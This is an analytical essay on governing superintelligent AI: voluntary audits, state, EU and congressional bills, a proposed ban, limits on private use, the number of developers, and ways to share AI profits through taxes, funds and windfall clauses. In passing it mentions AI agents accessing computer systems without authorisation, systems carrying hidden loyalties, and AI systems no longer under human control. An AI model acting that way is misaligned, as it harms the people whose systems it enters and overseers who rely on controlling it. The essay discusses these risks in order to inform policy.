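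The accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The heads of several other technology companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). A public promise still matters, since Anthropic, for example, now has public shareholders who could sue if it misled them about its audits.

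The auditor matters most, because the company controls or appoints everyone else. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him. But each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, and Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. The same arrangement failed at the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, about half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001.

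The companies agreed on deadlines in December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each will form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. An auditor hired at the end of December would have a month to prepare for that meeting, which is enough time to read the company's documents but hardly enough to test its models thoroughly.

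The officials at that meeting belong to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The force has told laboratories to report incidents and has 120 days to start producing results (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its four leaders, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon memo justifying Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic therefore has to discuss its safety failures with an official whose department it is fighting in court.

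*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says the task force may also let the industry set up its own regulator. American stockbrokers have one, FINRA, which can fine members and expel them from the trade. It has that power because the law makes brokers join and a government agency supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI company could leave its regulator. Companies that meet to agree on standards also risk breaking competition law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

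### Legal duties, from Illinois to Brussels

American states have gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires safety audits, under SB 315. In October, California added laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, had already ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight, as ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports. These laws are too new to show whether outside auditors find problems that companies miss.

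The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if the risk is serious, order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. The EU has postponed the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, until December 2027 and August 2028.

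The EU AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A company that kept a superintelligent system in California and used it only for its own research would probably avoid most of the Act's requirements. Yet such exclusive access is one of the main ways a company's leaders could gain power over everyone else.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress in July 2026. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, even when only their own staff used them. Developers would also publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, but could remove trade secrets and security details.

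Independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the government, would assess the largest developers. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing technical standards into law, because tests go out of date quickly. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes such verifiers, wants them to compete and stresses that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work proved poor. Competition could improve the tests, but it could also let developers choose the most lenient verifier. The threat of losing a licence helps only if the government can discover a bad assessment before the model does serious harm.

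The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year would cost Anthropic up to $365 million, or about 0.6% of its annualised revenue in July 2026, compared with nearly $2 billion under the EU's 3% limit. A company competing for a lead worth hundreds of billions of dollars might decide to pay the fine rather than comply.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises bills, the act defines catastrophic risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. That definition might not cover a chief executive who used an obedient system to gain control of the government without hurting anyone or damaging property.

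Thresholds based on revenue could leave another gap. PolicyRisk puts them at $50 million for large developers and $5 billion for very large ones, while BillTrack50 says spending on AI development also counts. If the strictest checks apply only to firms that exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds, a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and kept its best system for itself could escape them.

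In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Unless Congress passes the bill before the new members take their seats in January, someone will have to introduce it again.

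### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent systems permanently. Under the bill they unveiled on 23 September, developers of other advanced AI would have to pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations could bring 20 years in prison.

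*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes two kinds of system that would be illegal. The first could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

ABC News describes the first definition as covering a system that "exceeds" human ability, which is a stricter test than matching it. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale match people across many tasks, yet a system that did only that would fall far short of superintelligence in the usual sense. The definition's reach also depends on whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best expert in each field. The second definition is closer to the danger that worries the sponsors, but nobody could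 safely test whether a system was able to overthrow a government.

The bill would also ban systems that show certain warning signs, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Taken literally, the ban on deception could cover a program that bluffs at poker, so the new department would have to write a much narrower test for each sign.

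Enforcing the ban would be hardest before a model existed, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Inspectors would need to measure something in advance, such as the amount of computing. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the bill's text (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Training on that scale requires large data centres, which are hard to hide.

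A fixed limit on training compute would soon be out of date. Davidson and colleagues project that in 2030 the biggest AI company will run 10^23 operations a second, a rate that would pass 10^26 operations in about 17 minutes. Better algorithms would also let developers get the same abilities from less computing. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually it would cover many ordinary models. They could instead inspect data centres and test models repeatedly during training, but that would require the kind of access that governments now have to nuclear plants.

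Other countries could also go ahead with development. The bill requires the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the American ban would take effect whether or not any were reached. The United States would lose its lead after about four months if the developers of the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, kept up their pace without new American models to learn from.

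A ban nevertheless has one advantage over audits, which is that it doesn't require people to understand a system more intelligent than they are. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, and one OpenAI safety researcher said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Casar, who hopes for medical breakthroughs, also says the bill would not stop all AI. A system that was superhuman only at designing proteins would probably remain legal, so society would not have to give up every benefit.

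On the day of the accord, Trump made the word "superintelligence" more ambiguous by telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He also told them to draft a federal definition within 60 days. If Congress adopted that usage, lawmakers would need another name for what Sanders wants to ban.

### Limiting what a company can keep for itself

Safety rules usually concern the harm a model might do to other people. Cotra also worries about what the model's owner might do with it, and suggests two remedies.

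Cotra's first proposal is that companies should have to sell access to any model they use internally. Rivals, governments and critics could then use the same system to defend themselves, and the leading company could not build up a secret workforce of superior AI. OpenAI did not sell access to the model behind the 722 mathematical manuscripts it published in October 2026. Under Cotra's rule, it would have had to offer the model to customers or stop using it.

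The company might still keep most of the benefit by charging a very high price or reserving most of its chips for its own work, so the law would also have to regulate the price and the amount of access. The remedy also conflicts with the careful release of dangerous models. Without exceptions, Cotra's rule would have stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, unless its own staff had also stopped using the model.

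A narrower rule could require companies to give early access to vetted buyers, including rivals and several branches of government. If only the president had the best system, members of Congress and judges would struggle to challenge his claims about a threat or a surveillance programme. Congress could give such a system to the Government Accountability Office, which already investigates federal agencies for Congress. Giving all three branches access would make it harder for a president and a company to act together.

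Cotra's second remedy is to require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Companies would also need internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do something different. The remedy would work best against plainly illegal orders, such as to hack a rival or forge evidence. It would do little against a company that gained power legally, and it would make models obey bad laws as well as good ones.

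Cotra says that both remedies would need a third party to verify compliance. Amodei suggested one in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories. He committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator in the building can watch a training run and question the people running it, while an auditor who visits once a year depends much more on the company's records.

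American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s. Those inspectors work for the government, which can shut a plant down. A company that has invited evaluators in can ask them to leave, so evaluators need a legal right to stay and to report what they find. They also need records of what the company's chips are doing. Otherwise, staff could secretly train a second version of the model.

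The government needs checking too. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in which the government would examine frontier models before their release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the White House to publish the framework for those reviews and argues that the public must be able to oversee the government. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes it easy to imagine officials using a secret safety review to punish a company for refusing a contract term.

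### A few developers or many

Strict rules may drive smaller developers out, and it is unclear whether that would make the world safer.

The best argument for having few developers is that mistakes could be irreversible. Bostrom and colleagues explain how a race leads developers to spend less on safety research, reject delays, and resist control methods that slow the system down or require extra computing. A developer with a rival two weeks behind might release a model despite a worrying test result that it could spend six months investigating if it had no close rival.

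Each extra developer is another possible source of a catastrophe. If each had a 1% chance a year of causing one, independently of the others, the annual risk would be about 3% with three developers and about 26% with 30. The 1% is made up, and competition could raise the risk from every developer. If the developers published their models' parameters, far more people could cause harm.

The best argument for many developers is that nobody can be trusted with a monopoly on the most powerful technology. Inspectors can check a single developer more thoroughly, but they have nothing to compare its system with. If they miss a hidden loyalty in that system, no rival system can expose or resist it. A monopolist would also have more money to influence the inspectors, and the government would find it harder to punish a company it could not replace. Several developers can test one another's models and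 hire people who report misconduct at a competitor.

Whether it is safer to have few developers or many depends on the kind of harm. If one released pathogen could kill millions, safety depends mostly on how careful the least careful developer is. If the danger is a coup, the strength of the second-best developer matters more, because its systems might be able to stop the leading developer. Having three developers instead of one would therefore provide much of the protection against a monopoly, while going from three to 30 would mostly add ways for something to go wrong.

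That makes a small group of closely inspected developers look attractive, but Cotra doubts that anyone could keep them equally strong. Automated research could quickly widen small gaps between them, and the government would then depend on one company even though it had licensed three. The government could make the leader share its system with the others, but that would help the least careful of them and give them all less reason to invest. A small group could also fix prices more easily.

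### One public project

A single government-run project could end the race between domestic companies and put elected officials in charge. Those officials could delay a dangerous system without having to answer to investors, and the project's profits would belong to the public. The United States built the atomic bomb this way, and no private company has owned one since.

A public project would give its full power to whoever led the government. In the most detailed estimate of the risk that a few people take control, more than half of the risk comes from routes involving a head of government, and a public project would remove one of the obstacles to those routes. Other countries would also see the project as a threat and might try to sabotage it. It would need even stronger checks than a company would, including access for opposition politicians and courts, and inspectors whom the president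 could not dismiss.

An international project could prevent any one country from dominating the others. Its members could place the computers in several countries and require votes from several governments before anyone used the system for military purposes. Slow decisions would be an advantage, since nobody could quickly turn the project against the other members. Bostrom and colleagues note that centralised control of a dangerous technology could also stop others from using it destructively.

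In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A country leading in AI would be similarly tempted to keep its advantage until everyone else had complied.

International monitoring requires less trust than a joint project, because each country keeps its own industry and inspectors only look for forbidden projects. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material. A similar agency for AI could track chips and inspect large data centres, although it might miss a dangerous advance in algorithms. Monitoring seems a more realistic first step, and any joint project would need it anyway to check that nobody was building a rival system in secret.

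### What Congress could pass

In 2026, AI agents accessed real computer systems without authorisation. Politicians now had actual incidents to respond to, not just predictions, and companies found it harder to argue that their own controls were enough. In a September poll reported in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

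The issue also divides both parties. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, both oppose the spread of data centres. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than superintelligence, so the result is weak evidence of which rules voters want.

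From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end debate on most bills in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. He has resisted calls for more government oversight and told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

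Sanders's ban is therefore very unlikely to become law while Trump is president. Reporting duties and independent audits have a better chance, because some Republicans and several large developers support them. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write such bills. AP reports that lawmakers still disagree about whether federal rules should replace state ones, and this could delay even a modest law.

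States may act sooner than the federal government. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. A developer that wants to sell nationwide may find it easiest to meet the strictest state's rules everywhere. But no state can negotiate a treaty, and a developer could move its laboratory out of a state that demanded too much.

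## Who receives the gains

Safety rules limit who may build a superintelligent system, but they don't redistribute the builder's profits. If one company's system did most of the world's intellectual work, the company's shareholders would collect money that now goes to hundreds of millions of employees. Governments would normally tax some of that money and spend it on everyone else, but much of their revenue comes from taxes on wages, which would be shrinking.

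### Why taxing wages may not be enough

Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and the government takes 30% of them, which raises 18% of national income. If wages fall to 20% of income, the same tax raises 6%, and the government would need a rate of 90% to get back to 18%. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the most a government can raise from wages, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%.

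Revenue from taxes on wages might not fall. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that total wages can hold up in a booming economy even if their share of national income shrinks. If national income tripled while the share of wages fell from 60% to 20%, a tax on wages would raise as much as before, but the government would have many more people to support with it.

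Governments could instead tax profits, but companies can move profits between countries. A developer's main asset is a file of parameters, which it can assign to a subsidiary in a low-tax country far more easily than it could move a factory. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. But in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the tax's main rules, and most leading AI companies are American.

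### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that AI companies sign binding contracts in advance to donate part of any enormous profits, with the share rising as profits grow relative to world output. The report uses profits of 1% of world output as a rough threshold for a windfall, and found no company that had ever earned that much in a year.

The table applies the report's example rates to a company whose profits equal 2% of world output. If world output is $100 trillion, roughly the 2023 figure, those profits are $2 trillion.

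| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Share of the slice given away | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $200 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |
| Total | | $209 billion |

The company would give away just over 10% of its profits. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, so earning more never leaves the company worse off. A company with profits equal to 10% of world output would give away about 18% of them.

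The OECD counted about $212 billion in official aid from rich governments in 2024, so another $209 billion would roughly double it. Shared equally among everyone on Earth, $209 billion would be about $25 each, too little to replace most people's wages. O'Keefe and colleagues say the rates are only an illustration. Under those rates, donations would begin at profits of $100 billion, which is more than OpenAI's reported annual revenue.

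### Would a company keep the promise?

American directors have to act in their company's interest, so shareholders might sue over a promise to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. In their example, a company signing in 2019 has a 1% chance of a windfall that would oblige it to give away $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $650 million, which the largest corporate donors could afford.

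That argument weakens as a windfall becomes closer or more likely. If the chance stays at 1% but the wait is ten years instead of 41, the expected cost rises to about $17 billion. A 10% chance would raise it to $170 billion. The companies most likely to owe money therefore have the least reason to sign, and their directors would find the promise harder to defend in court.

The report also considers how a company might escape the contract after signing. It could move profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should count the whole group's profits. It could sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit. It could fight the contract in court with far better AI than its opponents had. The report suggests giving the organisation that distributes the money access to the company's AI for any lawsuit, but a company already breaking the contract might refuse that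 access. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a legal critique, argues that there is no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks the contract.

O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes the money to be effective and accountable, and to give the public some say. But they also suggest giving companies some influence to encourage them to sign. The more influence a company has, the more its donation resembles spending on its own projects. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a proposed body that would hold the assets for all of humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest.

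Signing a windfall clause might benefit developers as a group. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models an AI race in which the clause shrinks the winner's prize, giving companies less reason to neglect safety. No company appears to have signed one.

OpenAI once had a similar rule, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and would have given anything above that to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in October 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead. The non-profit may do better under this arrangement if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but worse if profits are extremely large, which is the case the Windfall Clause was written for.

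### Taxing spending, capital or computing power

A tax law would bind even companies that refused to promise to share their gains. Korinek and Lockwood would rely first on consumption taxes, such as value-added tax, because people pay them when they spend, whether the money came from a salary or from shares. These taxes also don't discourage saving. But an owner who earns $10 billion and spends $100 million pays only $20 million in tax at a rate of 20%. The rest is taxed only when someone spends it, and until then the owner can use it to buy companies or political influence.

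Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) argues for steeply progressive taxes on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't avoid them by moving their wealth. Until now, building more machines has tended to raise wages, because machines needed workers. If robots and AI no longer need workers, building more of them won't raise wages, and large fortunes will keep growing. A fortune that earns 10% a year and reinvests nine-tenths of the return grows more than fivefold in 20 years, while a family that has to spend its whole return gets no richer.

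Their forecast depends on machines replacing nearly all labour. The one exception Bostrom and colleagues mention is that customers may want some things made by hand. If people spent much of their new wealth on human teachers, musicians and waiters, wages would keep a larger share.

Korinek and Lockwood object to most capital taxes in the near term because these taxes discourage investment. They would tax only rents, the part of a profit above what was needed to attract the investment, such as a monopolist's extra profits. In practice, it is hard to tell a rent from a reward for risk. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten developers, nine fail, and the tenth returns $120 billion. The tenth looks very profitable, but the investors as a group have made only 20%. A 90% tax on its profit would leave them with a large loss unless the government refunded most of the money lost on the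 other nine.

Weinzierl is less worried about taxing capital. Most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits, partly because people wouldn't accept an economic system that left owners untaxed. He expects that reason to become stronger if AI makes a few owners extremely rich. Any investment lost to these taxes would also matter less in an economy that already produced plenty.

A tax on computing power would be easier to collect, because large data centres are hard to hide. But it would charge a hospital at the same rate as a monopolist, and companies could build their data centres abroad. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a charge on AI use at the point of sale. Korinek and Lockwood would apply such taxes only to final customers, since a tax on business use would raise costs at every stage of production. People who run open-weight models at home would avoid a tax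 on sales.

Korinek and Lockwood support taxing AI capital in a more distant future where AI systems use most resources for purposes that never serve human consumers. In a simple model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at 4%. A 4% tax on $100 trillion of such capital would raise $4 trillion a year, or nearly $500 per person worldwide. If the capital grew by 10% a year before tax, it would still double about every 12 years. Weinzierl asks why AI systems that people no longer controlled would let anyone tax them.

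### Public funds and shares

A government can also own part of the AI companies. Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and puts its oil revenue into a fund now worth roughly $2 trillion, more than $350,000 per Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year. Alaska invests part of its oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025.

Both governments started with oil that companies couldn't move. A public AI fund would have to get its shares by buying them, taxing companies or asking for donations. Buying them early would be cheaper, but the fund would lose money if it chose the wrong company.

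A government fund that held shares in AI companies would pay people very little unless those companies became far more valuable. A 10% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $100 billion. If the fund paid out 4% of that each year, each American would get about $12. If the company's value grew a hundredfold, each would get about $1,200. The fund is therefore best seen as insurance against one company capturing a large part of the economy. It would also give the government a conflict of interest, because strict safety rules could reduce the value of its shares.

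LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* proposes making AI companies pay a tax in shares instead of cash, so that the public would get a voice as well as revenue. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds the moral argument that the profits should be shared because generative AI draws its value from text and pictures that people produced over centuries.

### Cash or computing power

Cash is the simplest thing to give people, but it is expensive at a useful scale. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of the US economy. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports on a trial that gave 1,000 lower-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. The result is fairly reassuring for people who have jobs, but it is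 little evidence about a society with few jobs.

Weinzierl doubts that a universal basic income would keep such a society healthy. He suggests subsidising work that people find meaningful but that pays badly or not at all today. Somebody would then have to decide which work qualified, and people who couldn't do it would still need cash.

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested giving everyone a share of computing power instead, which they could use for their own projects, sell or donate. Its value would rise as AI became more useful. But Davidson and colleagues' projections imply that if all the computing power the largest AI company has by 2030 were divided among everyone on Earth, each share would run between about one human-level AI worker and one ten-thousandth of one. Chips also wear out and go out of date. People who needed rent money would sell their share, probably to someone richer, and end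 up with an amount of cash that depended on the price of computing.

### What companies and politicians proposed in 2026

In April, OpenAI published a 13-page list of ideas that included a public wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, taxes on automated labour and trials of a 32-hour working week, according to The Next Web (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that the list also included social programmes that respond quickly to job losses. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces the list, describes the ideas as early and exploratory, and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people developing them. The page doesn't commit OpenAI to giving the fund any shares.

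Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed plan in June, with different measures for different levels of American unemployment. If unemployment were about 5%, the plan would expand the investment accounts that the government now opens for children and let them hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that the accounts can currently hold only index funds. The accounts would grow slowly. With a 5% annual return, $1,000 invested at birth would become about $2,400 by age 18.

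At 10% unemployment, Anthropic's plan would extend unemployment insurance and have the government regulate how quickly companies replace workers. Those rules would have to apply to every company, because one that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, as it might with superintelligence, Anthropic suggests new taxes, basic income, wealth funds or shared ownership, but is less certain which would work. The company also committed $350 million to policy research and fellowships, about half a percent of its annualised revenue in July.

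Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued for a wealth tax in response to AI, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). The commentary is sceptical of AI taxes because nobody yet knows how AI will change the economy. That uncertainty is a fair reason to delay a tax on computing power, but a weaker reason to delay a public fund, which has to own the shares before they become valuable.

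### Well off but powerless

People who live on payments from a company or government may be comfortable and still have no way to object when the payer changes the terms. Unlike workers, who can strike, they have nothing to withhold. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the yearly dividend roughly in half to help with a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Voters later elected a governor who promised to restore it, but the legislature has kept paying less than the old formula would give. A population that depended entirely on such a payment would be in a much weaker position than Alaskans, who still had elections and jobs.

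Carvalho (2025) goes further in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, arguing that a rich elite that no longer needed workers would have no incentive to support a basic income and might also dismantle public education. He calls this outcome extreme and unlikely. Rich people also give money away for reasons other than self-interest, but it would be risky to make everyone else's income depend on their generosity.

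Governments could distribute ownership and votes as well as income, but shares don't always carry equal votes. A public fund with enough voting shares could replace a company's directors, and Norway's fund already votes at thousands of shareholder meetings a year. But Mark Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta and controls 61% of its votes, according to a headline that ran beside Kahn (2026), in *The times they are a-changin’*. He could outvote a public fund that owned every other share. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies could meet the Windfall Clause by donating non-voting shares, which would distribute income but not control.

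Somebody also has to cast the public's votes. If the president appoints the fund's managers, the president gains influence over the company. If 340 million citizens each hold a few voting shares, most will probably ignore the ballot. Congress could let citizens elect the managers, or split the shares among several independent funds. But these votes matter only while a court can make the company obey them.

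In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wants a balance of power in which no small group can dominate the rest, and thinks individuals need broad control over the AI tools they use. By that standard, a share of computing power could be worth more than its price in cash, because people could use it themselves, provided that the company running the data centre couldn't switch it off.

### Countries without a frontier developer

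An American tax on AI profits would mostly benefit Americans. Other countries might lose jobs to the same companies without being able to tax their profits. Poor countries would also lose a common route to growth, because cheap labour attracts fewer factories when machines are cheaper. Cash payments would be hard to deliver too. Anthropic cites an estimate that social protection schemes cover only 52% of the world's people.

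Consumption taxes would help somewhat, because the country where the customer lives collects them. Kenya, for example, charges value-added tax on digital services from foreign companies. But a government that taxes American technology companies more heavily may face retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

An international fund would have to choose how to divide its money. If it shared the $209 billion from the Windfall Clause equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, each would receive about $1.1 billion. That would be over $100,000 per person in Tuvalu, which has around 10,000 people, and less than a dollar per person in India. Equal payments per person would avoid this, and paying the poorest people first would do more good with the same money. But the governments of rich countries might then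 have little reason to support the fund.

Some benefits could arrive without a transfer of money. Gilead's HIV-prevention drug lenacapavir has a list price of $28,218 a year in the United States. Gilead has licensed other manufacturers to sell it in 120 poorer countries, and two of them plan to charge about $40 a year from 2027. A medicine designed by a superintelligent system could spread in the same way if it were cheap to make. However, the patent holder chooses which countries to include. Gilead left out Brazil, although Brazilians had taken part in the drug's trials.

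Pupils in Sierra Leone have already learned from a foreign company's AI tutor. The computing for an open-weight tutor would cost about $13 per pupil a year, which is trivial for a rich country. But the World Bank's *Education Finance Watch 2024* puts education spending in low-income countries at about $55 per pupil a year. The tutor would take almost a quarter of that before the school had paid for tablets, electricity or a teacher.
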